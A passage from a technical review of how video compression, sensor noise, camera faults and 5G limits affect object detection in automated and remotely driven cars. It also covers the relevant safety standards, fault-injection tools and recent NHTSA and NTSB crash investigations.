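| LPIPS | −0.74 | −0.55 | −0.48 | −0.87 |

LPIPS was the best predictor throughout, but for small objects its correlation of −0.55 explains only about 30 per cent of the variation. The figures also measure agreement with the model's output on the original image, not with human labels. Scores designed for machines may do better. *Image Quality Assessment using Deep Features for Object Detection* (2022) proposes one based on the cosine transform that JPEG uses, and reports that it tracked detectors' performance more closely than common quality scores.

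An engineer could reasonably use LPIPS or IW-SSIM to narrow down the compression settings, then run the detector itself on those that remain, with separate scores for small objects and dark scenes. The retrained BRISQUE has a further advantage inside the car because it doesn't need the original video, which the receiving computer doesn't have. But the Warwick researchers retrained it on compression alone, so it might rate a night-time frame as good quality even if the encoder had smoothed away both the noise and the pedestrians.

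## Remote driving over 5G

A car with a remote driver must compress its video to send it over a mobile network, which carries far less data than the cables inside the car. In most proposals, the car drives itself until it meets something it was not designed for, such as a work zone, and then a person in a control room takes over. A server may also run a detector on the incoming video and draw boxes around people and vehicles to alert the driver. Compression affects both what the driver sees and what the detector finds.

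The video must also arrive quickly. The 5G Automotive Association, an industry group, allows 100 milliseconds from the capture of a frame to its display. According to *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, people can generally steer a car remotely with delays up to that limit, but they do much worse with longer delays and find steering nearly impossible above 500 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds and 7 metres in 500.

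### A bandwidth budget for one car

A remotely driven car mostly uploads data, but mobile operators design their networks mainly for downloads. Researchers at the University of Minnesota found that downloads on US 5G networks were 8 to 15 times as fast as uploads. In *Impact of Data Compression on Downstream AI Tasks*, they report upload speeds below 10 Mb/s in almost 70 per cent of measurements, below 20 Mb/s in 80 per cent and below 40 Mb/s in 90 per cent.

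The group's 2025 study gives much higher averages, from 47 to 78 Mb/s for three operators in Minneapolis. These come from bulk transfers meant to find each network's maximum speed. The two sets of figures must describe different conditions, because the first set could average even 47 Mb/s only if its fastest tenth averaged at least 340 Mb/s, about twice the highest upload speed in the Minneapolis tests.

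The table gives low and high estimates of the data rate for a car with six cameras and one LiDAR. The low estimates use the rates in the 2026 study, and the high estimates use the rates in the 2025 study.

| Source of data | Low estimate (Mb/s) | High estimate (Mb/s) |
|---|---|---|
| One camera | 2.7 | 8 |
| Six cameras | 16.4 | 48 |
| LiDAR | 44.5 (32 beams) | 277 (64 beams) |
| Total | 60.9 | 325 |

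Even the low total exceeds the upload speed in at least 90 per cent of the measurements. Without LiDAR, the upload speed would be high enough for six cameras at the low rate in only 20 to 30 per cent of the measurements. *Support of Teleoperated Driving with 5G Networks* (2026) cites the industry group's assumption of four cameras at 8 Mb/s each. The upload speed would be high enough for the resulting 32 Mb/s in at most 20 per cent of the measurements.

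The 2026 study uses its figures to argue that 5G can't carry uncompressed data, but its camera rates are far below the 750 Mb/s of uncompressed full-HD video, so they must already be for heavily compressed video. If six full-HD cameras shared 10 Mb/s, each would have 1.7 Mb/s, which would require compressing full 24-bit colour video by about 900:1. The prudent limit in the Warwick experiments was 72:1. The comparison is rough, because video at 30 frames per second should compress better than the 10 frames per second used at Warwick, but it shows how hard it would be to stay within that limit on a slow connection.

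*Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) describes a field test with better results. The test combined short-range roadside radio with 5G as a fallback, and video throughput was stable wherever the car had coverage. However, both links had gaps. Roadside radio could work well on a fixed shuttle route, but a robotaxi may need help on a street without it.

### Eighty-one samples from nuScenes

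To measure the effect on perception, the Minnesota researchers ran BEVFusion on 81 samples from nuScenes-mini, a small subset of nuScenes. Each sample contains six camera images and a LiDAR scan. They compressed the images with Motion JPEG at five settings from 5 to 30, where higher numbers mean more loss. Setting 5 reduced the data to a fifth of its original size and left the pictures looking much the same.

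The researchers reduced the LiDAR data by dividing space into cubes with sides of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 metre and merging the points inside each cube. They tested cameras and LiDAR separately and in all combinations, on detection and on segmentation of the road layout. Scores fell in every case, but more for some classes than for others.

| Compressed input | Task | Classes with especially large losses |
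|---|---|---|
| Camera images | Detection | Pedestrians, motorcycles |
| LiDAR | Detection | Traffic cones, pedestrians |
| Camera images | Segmentation | Drivable area, pedestrian crossings |
| LiDAR | Segmentation | Lane dividers, stop lines |

The sharp losses for pedestrians and motorcycles agree with the surveillance tests, in which compression did most harm to small objects and those with thin parts. Small size also explains the LiDAR result, because a traffic cone can fit inside a one-metre cube and merging may reduce it to a single point. Image compression reduced cone detection much less.

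The sample is too small to establish how large these differences are, rank the classes reliably or set a safe compression limit for other roads. Since nuScenes has two labelled samples per second, 81 samples cover only about 40 seconds of driving. A motorcycle that stays in view for ten seconds appears in 20 of them, so the drop for motorcycles could depend on just a few motorcycles. The general decline is still credible because the researchers used the same scenes at every setting.

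The researchers also identify an "optimal" setting, which combines the strongest image compression with 0.75-metre cubes. They chose it because it gave the highest mAP per unit of file size, a poor criterion for a safety system. If compression halves the file size and lowers mAP by 40 per cent, this ratio still improves by 20 per cent. An operator would do better to set a minimum recall for pedestrians and cyclists, then find the smallest file that meets it.

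### Was H.265 really worse than H.264?

In the 2025 study, H.265 reduced camera-based detection far more than H.264 did, and low-quality H.265 made bicycles nearly undetectable. The result is surprising because H.265 normally gives better pictures than H.264 at the same bitrate.

The most likely explanation is that the H.265 video was more heavily compressed. The researchers report 4.9 Mb/s for H.265 and 88 Mb/s for Motion JPEG, but give no bitrate or quality setting for H.264. *Semantic-aware Video Compression for Automotive Cameras* (Wang, Chan and Donzella, 2022) puts the default compression ratios at about 250:1 for H.264 and 375:1 for H.265, so even with default settings the H.265 file would be about a third smaller.

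In the fisheye tests, too, H.265 lowered detection more than H.264 did but also compressed the images more. The Minnesota result therefore gives no good reason to avoid H.265. A fair comparison would encode the same video with both codecs at each of several bitrates.

### Late frames, missing frames and lost detail

In the Minneapolis tests, compressing the front camera's video with H.265 instead of Motion JPEG cut the share of frames that missed the 100-millisecond deadline from 29.2 to 0.49 per cent, with both streamed over RTSP. That is still about nine late frames per minute, and they tend to arrive together when the connection is poor. With three cameras in one stream, 13 per cent of frames were late.

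Short drops in connection speed can cause long delays because unsent video builds up in a queue. Suppose a car produces 10 Mb/s of video and the connection falls to 5 Mb/s for two seconds, leaving 10 megabits unsent. If the connection then recovers to 12 Mb/s, only 2 Mb/s is available to clear the backlog. That takes another five seconds, during which every new frame waits behind older ones.

If the 5G connection is too slow for the video and the sender keeps every frame at full quality, the video falls behind, and the driver sees where a child was some time ago. The sender can prevent this delay by dropping frames or compressing them more. Dropping frames makes the video jerky, and a child who steps into the road may first appear several frames late. More compression keeps the motion smooth but may remove the child from the picture.

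WebRTC, a system used for video calls in web browsers, adjusts the bitrate automatically. Its median delay was 30 per cent lower than that of RTSP, which does not adapt. But when the connection suddenly slowed during one drive, WebRTC took about ten seconds to reduce its target bitrate from 40 to 15 Mb/s. The speed of a 5G connection can change within milliseconds, but by default WebRTC receives feedback only every two seconds or more.

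Switching between base stations also raised the average network delay per frame, from 48 to 89 milliseconds during a switch. On turns, when a remote driver most needs a clear view to the side, the phone that carried the video sometimes switched to a new station and back within 15 seconds. The researchers suggest using a second network operator as a backup. In a trial, this kept delays below 100 milliseconds except when the speed dropped suddenly.

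Detection scores on stored images do not account for these delays. Suppose a detector finds 80 per cent of people in lightly compressed video and 75 per cent in heavily compressed video. If everyone in a late frame counts as missed, late rates of 29.2 per cent for light compression and 0.49 per cent for heavy compression would reduce those figures to about 57 and 75 per cent. Heavier compression would be the safer choice. The Minnesota researchers measured delay and detection separately, so they could not calculate this combined score for their own system.

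### How much LiDAR can compensate

In Dong and colleagues' tests, clean LiDAR data largely made up for noisy images, and it might do the same for compressed ones. In the 2025 study, a LiDAR-only detector had an mAP of 0.70 on nuScenes, compared with 0.32 for a camera-only one.

The 2025 study reports that combining the two sensors improved detection by 171 per cent over cameras alone and 39.5 per cent over LiDAR alone. Applied to the camera score of 0.32 and the LiDAR score of 0.70, these gains would give the combined detector an mAP of 0.87 and 0.98. These results conflict, and both are far above the 0.685 that BEVFusion achieved on clean data in Dong and colleagues' tests, so the percentages may refer to compressed inputs. The researchers also found that adding video reduced the losses from LiDAR compression by 2.8 to 18.6 per cent, which shows cameras compensating for LiDAR, not the reverse.

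Over 5G, the larger problem is sending the LiDAR data fast enough. Merging the points within each half-metre cube reduced the 64-beam stream from 277 to 51 Mb/s, but a scan still took a median of two seconds to cross the network, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres. A compression program called Draco reduced the data to a third, but compressing and decompressing it took 62 of the available 100 milliseconds.

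LiDAR would therefore be more useful to a detector inside the car, which could send the remote driver its bounding boxes using very little data. LiDAR would still not replace the video, because it can't show the colour of a traffic light, and BEVFusion segmented the road layout better with cameras than with LiDAR.

### Spending bits on the road instead of the sky

An ordinary encoder may use many bits on leaves and brickwork that don't affect how the car should drive. Wang, Chan and Donzella, at the University of Warwick, used a segmentation network to find sky, vegetation and structures such as buildings, then compressed these areas more heavily than the rest of the image. They kept the higher quality for any block of 16 by 16 pixels that contained even one pixel from outside these areas.

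With H.265, raising the CRF by 5 in the less important areas made the files about 6 per cent smaller. The saving was small partly because the important areas covered 62 per cent of the average frame.

The researchers also kept the file size constant and moved bits from the background to the road. With H.264, they changed the CRF from 23 everywhere to 18 in important areas and 27 elsewhere. Segmentation IoU rose from 87.9 to 90.6 per cent, averaged over four broad categories: sky, vegetation, structures and everything important. For the important category alone, it rose only from 92.0 to 92.5 per cent. The researchers did not score pedestrians separately, so it is unknown whether their segmentation improved.

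The method took about 0.18 to 0.26 seconds per frame without special hardware, which is too slow for remote driving. Ordinary H.265 encoding was about as slow on the same computer, so faster hardware might solve the problem. Coloured spots appeared at some boundaries between areas of different quality, though the researchers report that these did not affect segmentation.

### OASIS adjusts compression to the detector's confidence

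*OASIS* (Wan, Park and Seok, 2026) describes a system for the link between a camera and the car's computer that changes the compression of each whole frame according to the detector's output. At its typical ratio of 6:1, one full-HD camera would still produce about 250 Mb/s, so OASIS could not send video over 5G. A remote-driving system could, however, use the same kind of feedback.

In the design, a circuit in the image sensor converts each block of 8 by 8 pixels into 64 coefficients and discards those that represent the finest detail. Discarding 54 of the 64, for example, gives a compression ratio of 6.4:1. The researchers tested the system with a computer model of this sensor.

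After each frame, a controller calculates

J = 64^(1−α) × x^α × c

Here x is the number of discarded coefficients, c is the detector's average confidence and α is the weight given to saving data. The controller compares J with its value for the previous frame and changes x in the direction that should increase J. It therefore compresses more when stronger compression barely lowers confidence, and less when confidence falls quickly.

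The table shows results on street videos of pedestrians from the MOT17 dataset. Link delay covers compression, transmission inside the car and decompression.

| Method | Ratio | Recall | Precision | Link delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1:1 | 72.9% | 80.8% | 12.4 ms |
| H.264 | 5.5:1 | 71.7% | 80.8% | 17.7 ms |
| OASIS | 5.5:1 on average | 70.8% | 81.2% | 4.5 ms |

OASIS was much faster than H.264 but missed slightly more people at the same compression ratio. Wan and colleagues put the performance loss at no more than 1.5 per cent, but recall fell by 2.1 percentage points in this test. On driving images from BDD100K, recall fell by 0.4 points at a compression ratio of 5.3:1.

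A more serious weakness is that the controller averages confidence only over the objects the detector finds. Suppose the detector finds four people with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.55 and 0.35, for an average of 0.69. If compression then makes it miss the fourth person, the average rises to 0.80. J rises too, so the controller may compress the next frame even more.

The researchers justify using confidence by showing that it correlates almost perfectly with precision. But precision does not account for missed people. The fall in recall and slight rise in precision on MOT17 are the expected result of this weakness.

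### Video coding for machines

MPEG, the standards group that helped develop H.264 and H.265, is working on two standards for video that software will analyse. SIGMM Records' *MPEG Column* reports that at MPEG's 156th meeting, Video Coding for Machines (VCM) reached the final draft stage and Feature Coding for Machines (FCM) reached the preceding draft stage.

VCM adds several steps to an ordinary codec. An encoder can lower the resolution, simplify the background, reduce the number of brightness levels and leave out frames in which little seems to change. The receiver estimates the missing frames from those before and after them. This is risky for remote driving because the receiver can't interpolate between two frames until the second has arrived. If the encoder keeps one frame in eight at 30 frames per second, the real frames are 0.27 seconds apart.

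With FCM, the car runs the first layers of the perception model and sends their output, called features, to a server that runs the rest. *Emerging Standards for Machine-to-Machine Video Coding* (Eimon, Adzic and colleagues, 2025) compared FCM and VCM with ordinary compressed video. On one set of test videos, a detector scored an mAP of 63.7 without compression. FCM reached about 62.3 at 1 to 1.9 Mb/s, while ordinary video needed roughly 8 to 22 Mb/s for similar accuracy. VCM scored only 51.3 at more than 4.1 Mb/s.

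At high bitrates, VCM scored 52.4 in a tracking test, compared with 50.2 without compression, but its accuracy dropped sharply below 0.3 Mb/s. Eimon and Merlos report in *Feature Coding for Scalable Machine Vision* that FCM reduced bitrate by an average of 85 per cent across several vision tasks.

These savings would help on a slow 5G connection, but a remote driver can't watch features because they no longer look like images, so the car would have to send a separate video for the driver. The car would also have to run the first part of the same model that the server uses, which could make updates harder.

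A neural codec could save data while still producing pictures. In *Symmetric Entropy-Constrained Video Coding for Machines*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one to keep the information that a general-purpose vision network extracts from an image. It needed 46 per cent less data than the H.266 reference encoder for the same detection performance, and 45 per cent less for the same tracking performance.

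### When the encoder's detector misses someone

An encoder guided by a detector has a risk similar to BLUE's. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the encoder may remove detail that a better detector on the server, or the remote driver, could have used.

Qi, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Spend the Bits Where the Tiny Objects Are*, measured how many tiny objects in aerial photographs are lost when a detector chooses which regions to send and the encoder leaves everything else grey. With a common confidence threshold of 0.25, the selected regions failed to cover 41.5 per cent of the objects smaller than 16 by 16 pixels. This was more than all the tiny objects lost to compression or missed by the receiving detector. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 saved many of the uncovered objects but used more data.

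The researchers then weighed each region's expected number of correct detections against its size in bytes. Suppose a distant pedestrian has a 15 per cent chance of being a correct detection and takes up 200 bytes, while a nearby car has a 90 per cent chance and takes up 4,000. The pedestrian's region has more than three times as many expected correct detections per byte, so the encoder would select it first, although a threshold of 0.25 would exclude it.

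This method needed 42 per cent less data than a tuned threshold to reach the same AP for tiny objects, but 25 per cent more for objects of all sizes, because it dropped large regions first when data was scarce. A car could not use it unchanged, because objects that look large in the image are often close. The encoder would have to give extra weight to objects near the car or in its path.

The Warwick method is less extreme than leaving parts of the frame grey. It lowers the quality of areas the network recognises as sky, vegetation or a structure, so a pedestrian the network can't identify stays sharp unless it mistakes them for part of a wall or hedge. VCM encoders add a margin around each detected region and combine regions over several frames, which helps when a detector briefly loses someone but not when it has never found them.

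VCM's option to leave out frames carries a similar risk. In one mode, the encoder compares the boxes around tracked objects and omits frames in which the boxes have barely moved. If a pedestrian without a box stepped off the kerb, the encoder could still omit the frames that show it.

The detector that guides the encoder can run on either the original video or the compressed one. The Warwick network uses the original, so missing a pedestrian in one frame doesn't degrade its input for the next. In OASIS, the detector uses the compressed video, so one miss can lead to more compression and another miss. A remote-driving system with such feedback should limit how far it can compress any part of the frame and regularly send a lightly compressed image of the whole scene. Testers should also count the people missed in the areas the encoder degraded, because a high average score could hide these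 misses.

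## Camera fault testing at General Motors and what the safety standards ask

Carmakers also need to know how their software reacts when a camera or its cable fails. Most real cameras can't produce a fault on command, so engineers have to wait for one to appear in a vehicle or try to provoke one by manipulating cables or recreating harsh conditions. *How GM “breaks” camera streams on purpose to help build safer vehicles* (Rai, 2026) describes a device at General Motors (GM) that avoids this by imitating a camera and inserting errors into its data.

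The device uses a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. The device generates a test pattern, packages it as a production camera would and sends it over the same hardware interface to the car's central computer. That computer controls which fault the FPGA inserts, so engineers can repeat a test exactly, down to the frame number.

### How the camera link detects errors

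The link uses MIPI CSI-2, a common format for sending camera data to a processor. CSI-2 divides each frame into packets. Short packets mark events such as the start and end of a frame. A long packet usually carries one line of pixels. It starts with a header that gives the type and length of the data, and ends with a checksum.

An error in the header could make the receiver end the line in the wrong place, so CSI-2 protects the header with an error-correcting code. In a small code of this kind, the sender adds three parity bits to four data bits a, b, c and d. The parity bits record whether a + b + d, a + c + d and b + c + d are even (0) or odd (1). For the data 1011, they are 0, 1 and 0. If interference flips c, the receiver gets 1001 and calculates parity bits of 0, 0 and 1, so the second and third don't match the ones sent. Only c is in the second and third sums but not the first, so the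 receiver flips it back. The CSI-2 code works on the same principle, and it corrects one wrong bit in a header and detects two.

The checksum for the pixels is a cyclic redundancy check (CRC). The sender divides the line's data by a fixed value, using binary arithmetic without carries, and appends the 16-bit remainder. The receiver repeats the division and compares the results. A mismatch shows that there is an error but not where it is, so the receiver can't repair the line. A completely scrambled line has about a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. An eight-megapixel camera sends about 65,000 lines per second, so if a broken cable scrambled all of them, roughly one per second would pass and the receiver would detect the errors in the rest.

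The table lists faults that the GM device can insert and a check that should reveal each one.

| Inserted fault | Check |
|---|---|
| Wrong checksum for a line | CRC |
| Damaged packet header | Error-correcting code |
| Dropped or shortened line | Count of lines and pixels |
| Missing end-of-frame marker | Time limit for each frame |
| Frozen frame | Frame counter, or comparison with the previous frame |
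| Broken or shorted cable | Loss of signal |

Such tests can expose software that ignores a failed check or displays an old frame as if it were live. Rai reports faster debugging and better product quality, but gives no figures for either and no detection scores. A test pattern contains no pedestrians, so the setup as described can't measure how a fault affects detection. The device can also manipulate the pixel stream, perhaps to imitate dead pixels or noise, but Rai doesn't specify how.

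### Why a noisy image passes the check

A valid checksum shows only that the data almost certainly arrived as sent, because the camera calculates the checksum after it has measured the light. If shot noise makes a pixel collect 14 electrons instead of 10, the camera sends the value for 14 with a checksum that matches it. A stuck pixel's wrong value also gets a matching checksum. If an encoder has replaced a pedestrian's leg with plain wall, a checksum added afterwards matches the altered image.

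Some sensors can send a known test frame for the receiver to check. According to onsemi, this mostly tests the data path and often misses the analogue circuits, which take up more than half the area of most modern sensors. The test also interrupts the video.

Sensor noise can help reveal a frozen frame. Two RAW images of a still scene almost never match in every pixel, so an exact repeat suggests that the camera has stopped capturing. This check is less reliable on compressed video, because an encoder can skip every block of an unchanging scene and produce identical frames even when the camera is working.

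### ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

Two international standards address different parts of road vehicle safety. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. It distinguishes a fault, such as a broken transistor, from the error it causes, such as a pixel that always reads zero, and from the failure that may follow, such as a car that doesn't brake.

Engineers classify hazards under ISO 26262 by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to the most demanding, D. The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, and how easily someone could control the outcome. (onsemi describes the second factor as the probability of a failure, which is a different quantity.)

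ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers hazards caused by an inadequate design or specification when nothing has malfunctioned. A detector that can't find people in fog is an example. Each of the main kinds of image degradation can fall under either standard, depending on the cause.

| Degradation | ISO 26262: malfunction | ISO 21448: no malfunction |
|---|---|---|
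| Dead pixel | A transistor breaks and the camera fails to correct the pixel | The sensor's specification allows a few dead pixels, but the detector can't cope with them |
| Low-light noise | A failing power supply adds stripes | Shot noise hides a person although every part works |
| Over-aggressive encoder setting | A software bug raises the QP above its limit | Engineers chose a limit that erases distant pedestrians |

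It is difficult to classify failures by cause when different causes produce the same image. In *Impact of Power Supply Noise on Image Sensor Performance in Automotive Applications*, Gilroy (2020) developed a way to measure how electrical noise on a sensor's power supply produces noise along image rows, which appears as stripes. The stripes result from a malfunction if the supply is faulty, but they fall under ISO 21448 if the supply meets a specification that was too loose.

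The definition of a fault is also debatable. In the most conservative view onsemi describes, any output that differs from a fault-free sensor's in even one pixel is an unsafe fault. Taken literally, this would make every sensor faulty, since random noise makes even two healthy sensors produce different images. Possenti and colleagues assign each problem to a standard by its root cause, but accept that some problems, such as calibration that drifts with age, could fall under either standard. A safety team could handle such cases by setting one limit for total noise, whatever its cause.

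Under ISO 26262, engineers also estimate diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous hardware failures that a safety mechanism detects or controls. onsemi warns that some sensor makers take their figures from general guidelines in the standard, which can exaggerate coverage. The company recommends injecting faults into a sensor design instead. A typical sensor has more than 1.5 million logic gates, too many to test one by one, but a random sample of about 400 faults is enough to estimate the share detected to within five percentage points. This estimate applies only to the kinds of faults the engineers sample. Shot noise is not a hardware fault, so a sensor with high diagnostic coverage can still produce an unusable image at night.

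### What IEEE 2020 measures

IEEE 2020-2024 is a standard for automotive image quality whose working title was IEEE P2020. IEEE approved it on 11 December 2024, published it on 21 March 2025 and lists it as active. Another P2020 project is under way, and its scope includes how installation in a vehicle affects image quality.

Imatest's *IEEE 2020-2024 standard* lists seven performance indicators: flare, geometric calibration, noise, dynamic range, sharpness (measured as spatial frequency response), flicker and contrast. *A review of IEEE P2020 noise metrics* (Skorka and Romanczyk, 2022) explains that the noise part adapts older methods to car cameras, allowing for fisheye lenses, near-infrared imaging, a wide range of temperatures and the 16-bit to 32-bit data of high-dynamic-range sensors. An engineer can use RAW video of test charts to measure random and fixed-pattern noise and plot a photon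 transfer curve.

In *Evaluation of Signal and Noise Metrics of High Dynamic Range Image Sensors*, Skorka, Ispasoiu and colleagues (2024) note that car cameras mostly run in high-dynamic-range mode, but engineers optimised the older procedures for ordinary sensors.

One of the contrast measures, the contrast signal-to-noise ratio, is close to what a detector needs. Image Engineering, which sells test equipment, defines it in *IEEE-2020* as the mean contrast between two areas divided by the standard deviation of that contrast. The ratio is about 0.6 for the dark coat and the wall in the earlier example.

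IEEE describes the standard as a set of test methods that help carmakers and suppliers compare cameras. A carmaker still has to find out how much noise its own detector can tolerate. None of the seven indicators specifically covers compression or defective pixels, and one bad pixel among eight million would barely change an average noise figure.

### From noise factors to requirements

Before setting a requirement, engineers need a list of everything that could degrade the image. Chan (2020), in *A Framework to Analyze Noise Factors of Automotive Perception Sensors*, set out a method for making one, and *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection* applied the approach to cameras. The camera study identified 30 noise factors and sorted them into five groups:

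- differences between individual cameras, such as lens quality
- changes over time, such as ageing electronics
- usage, such as scratches and dirt
- the environment, such as low light and heat
- interactions with the rest of the car, such as an unstable power supply

For each factor, the researchers recorded whether it changes pixel brightness, pixel position, the frame rate or the number of dropped frames. They then simulated two factors, an obstructed view and distortion by the windscreen. The loss in detection from both together differed from the sum of the separate losses, so testing one factor at a time can give misleading results.

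In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) turn this list into requirements. They keep 22 factors that alter the picture and give each two or three states. Low illumination, for example, is either normal or high, and a lens scratch is absent, low or high. They then list the possible combinations within each group.

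| Group | Factors | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between cameras | 5 | 72 |
| Changes over time | 4 | 36 |
| Usage | 6 | 108 |
| Environment | 3 | 12 |
| Interactions with the car | 4 | 24 |

The usage group would have 144 combinations if every state could occur with every other. The researchers remove those they consider impossible, which leaves 108. That total would be consistent with a rule that a vehicle impact always moves the sensor.

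Each combination becomes a condition attached to a performance requirement. In the paper's example, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, from 50 metres before the crossing. The first condition is a camera with no degradation from use, and further conditions add problems such as a scratched lens or dirt.

There are 252 combinations if the groups remain separate, but more than 80 million if any combination in one group can occur with any in another. The finding about combined losses is a reason to test across groups. Rather than test every combination, testers could cover every pair of states with a few dozen, though this could miss effects that need three factors at once. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave choosing the most important combinations to future work.

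Their paper is a proposal that uses illustrative expert judgements and contains no detection tests. Its list omits video compression, and its states are coarse. For example, "high" low illumination could mean 100 electrons per pixel or 3, and a detector's performance changed greatly between those levels in the Glasgow test. TechWorks' *Report on noise factor analysis* (2026), from a UK project on simulating car sensors, covers new laboratory methods for testing noise factors. These methods could help define such states more precisely.

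### A worked example

Suppose a car approaches a crossing at 30 km/h at night, and a person in a dark coat is standing there. The car needs 22 metres for an emergency stop, under the assumptions of Feifel and colleagues. As it drives from 50 to 22 metres away from the person, it has 3.4 seconds, or about 100 frames at 30 frames per second, to detect them. Over that distance, the person would grow from about 84 to 190 pixels tall in the Cityscapes images.

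The noise comes from low light. As in the earlier examples, the coat yields 10 electrons per pixel, which gives an SNR of 2.3 on a cool night and 1.6 on a hot one.

The safety team next decides how much worse detection may get. Suppose the detector finds the person too late in 1 per cent of approaches in good light, and the team accepts 2 per cent in the dark. The allowable loss is then one percentage point. These figures are illustrative, and a real limit would depend on how often such encounters occur and whether another sensor could find the person. The requirement is based on approaches instead of frames because a detector that misses someone in 20 frames out of 100 may still find them in time.

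The team can then write down the conditions to test.

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Electrons per pixel from the coat | 100, 30, 10 |
| Dark noise | 3 electrons (cool), 5.5 electrons (hot) |
| Pixel defect | None, one dead column across the person |
| Compression | None, H.264 at QP 29 |

These values make 24 test cases. If the detector finds the person in time in all of 149 independent approaches, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of late detections is below 2 per cent. But a detector with a true rate of 1 per cent would fail this test more than three times in four, because it would have at least one late detection. The team would do better to record several hundred approaches and allow a few late detections.

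The same recordings can be used for all 24 cases if they are well lit and in RAW format. A program darkens each frame, adds the missing noise and the dead column, runs the ISP and then encodes the video. Encoding comes last so that the encoder has to compress the noise, as it would on the road. The team should also film some approaches in real darkness to check the simulation.

If the detector passes at 30 electrons but fails at 10, the team can improve it or restrict where and how fast the car may drive itself. A restriction works only if the car can detect that the light has fallen below the level at which the detector passed.

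### The Milan taxonomy and toolkit

A team without RAW recordings could start with the fault-injection toolkit that Possenti and colleagues at the Polytechnic University of Milan published in November 2026. The toolkit accompanies a classification of camera, LiDAR and radar faults by origin, and contains 94 routines for imitating them, including 41 for cameras.

| Origin | Camera routines | Camera example |
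|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 15 | Dead pixels |
| Environment | 13 | Dirt on the window in front of the camera |
| Calibration | 4 | Wrong correction for lens distortion |
| Software | 6 | Noise reduction that doesn't finish |
| Combination | 3 | Cracked lens with condensation |

Faults that vary in severity have four levels, from mild to extreme. The program applies faults to runs of consecutive frames. A crack keeps the same shape throughout a run, while a transient fault changes from frame to frame. For each frame, the program records the fault it added, the severity and the random numbers it used, so other researchers can reproduce the images and measure how quickly a monitor detects a fault.

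Some routines need a sequence of frames. One repeats the last good frame, as a crashed camera driver might. Another delivers frames up to 0.8 seconds late. A car at 30 km/h travels almost 7 metres in that time, so its distance estimates could be wrong even if the detector worked perfectly on each delayed frame.

The toolkit alters finished images, so it can't reproduce how demosaicing spreads a pixel defect, a weakness it shares with the Florence experiments. The researchers have not calibrated the severity levels against damaged cameras, so passing at "severe" doesn't show that a detector can handle any particular degree of physical damage. They illustrate the faults on single frames and report no detection scores. The program applies at most one routine to each frame, so a user would have to extend it to put a dead column in a noisy image. The classification's software faults include lost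 data and failed noise reduction, but not lossy compression.

Possenti and colleagues recommend treating results as evidence of a system's sensitivity and testing any fault detector trained on the simulated images on real degraded data.

### Monitoring the camera while driving

A car's software has to identify why an image is poor, because the right response depends on the cause. Possenti and colleagues recommend checking timestamps and frame sequences for missing or old frames, and comparing a camera's output with that of other sensors to detect whether the camera has moved out of alignment.

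A monitor could use the photon transfer curve to distinguish darkness from a failing sensor. Suppose a uniform patch of a RAW image yields 100 electrons per pixel and read noise is 3 electrons. The expected noise is 10.4 electrons. If the monitor measures about 10, the sensor is healthy and the car should respond to the darkness, for example by slowing down. If it measures 15, another source is adding almost 11 electrons of noise, and the system should rely less on that camera. The monitor would need to allow for fixed-pattern noise, heat and real texture in the patch. It would also need the RAW image, since a denoiser can hide the excess noise.

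Compression is easier to monitor. A decoder needs the QP to rebuild each block, so the receiving computer can check whether the encoder has exceeded the limit engineers tested. A high QP shows that the detector is working outside its tested conditions, but it does not show that a person has disappeared from the picture.

The monitor must detect a fault soon enough for the car to reach a safe state before the fault causes harm, within what onsemi calls the fault tolerant time interval. A sensor that runs at 60 frames per second and reports a fault within one frame does so in about 16 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 km/h moves 14 centimetres. Detecting the fault by checking the images in the main computer takes longer.

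A monitor that reacts to every odd frame would raise too many false alarms. At 30 frames per second, an error rate of one frame in 100,000 gives about one false alarm per hour. Waiting for three bad frames in a row would prevent many of these, but would take a tenth of a second.

If a single pixel is defective, the camera can add it to its defect map and keep operating. If a whole camera becomes unreliable, the system can give more weight to radar or LiDAR, as long as they don't have the same problem. Slowing down helps in almost every case, since halving the speed more than halves the stopping distance. The car can also stop or hand control to a driver, who needs enough warning to take over.

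### What investigations and recalls record

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is investigating late or missing warnings in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that perceives the road only with cameras. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it covered nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

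In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare and airborne particles, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla judged that an update to its detection of poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) how long FSD takes to recognise reduced visibility, alert the driver and disengage. It also asked for detection distances in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, but did not list sensor noise, pixel defects or compression. The request excludes conditions that a vehicle can clear, such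 as darkness, which headlights can deal with.

The request also covers Tesla's "direct photon-counting", which the company has said eliminates the degradation caused by glare. Even if it does, counting photons can't remove shot noise.

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), covers two fatal crashes in which Ford cars using the BlueCruise driver-assistance system hit stationary vehicles at night. The NTSB concludes that the cars' collision avoidance systems probably could not handle the combination of a stationary vehicle, highway speed and darkness. In its own investigation, NHTSA notes that poor lighting may limit the Ford system, which uses cameras and radar. But to avoid false detections at long range, Ford had also designed its adaptive cruise control not to respond to stationary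 objects at 62 mph or more, which could prevent a response even if the camera image were perfect.

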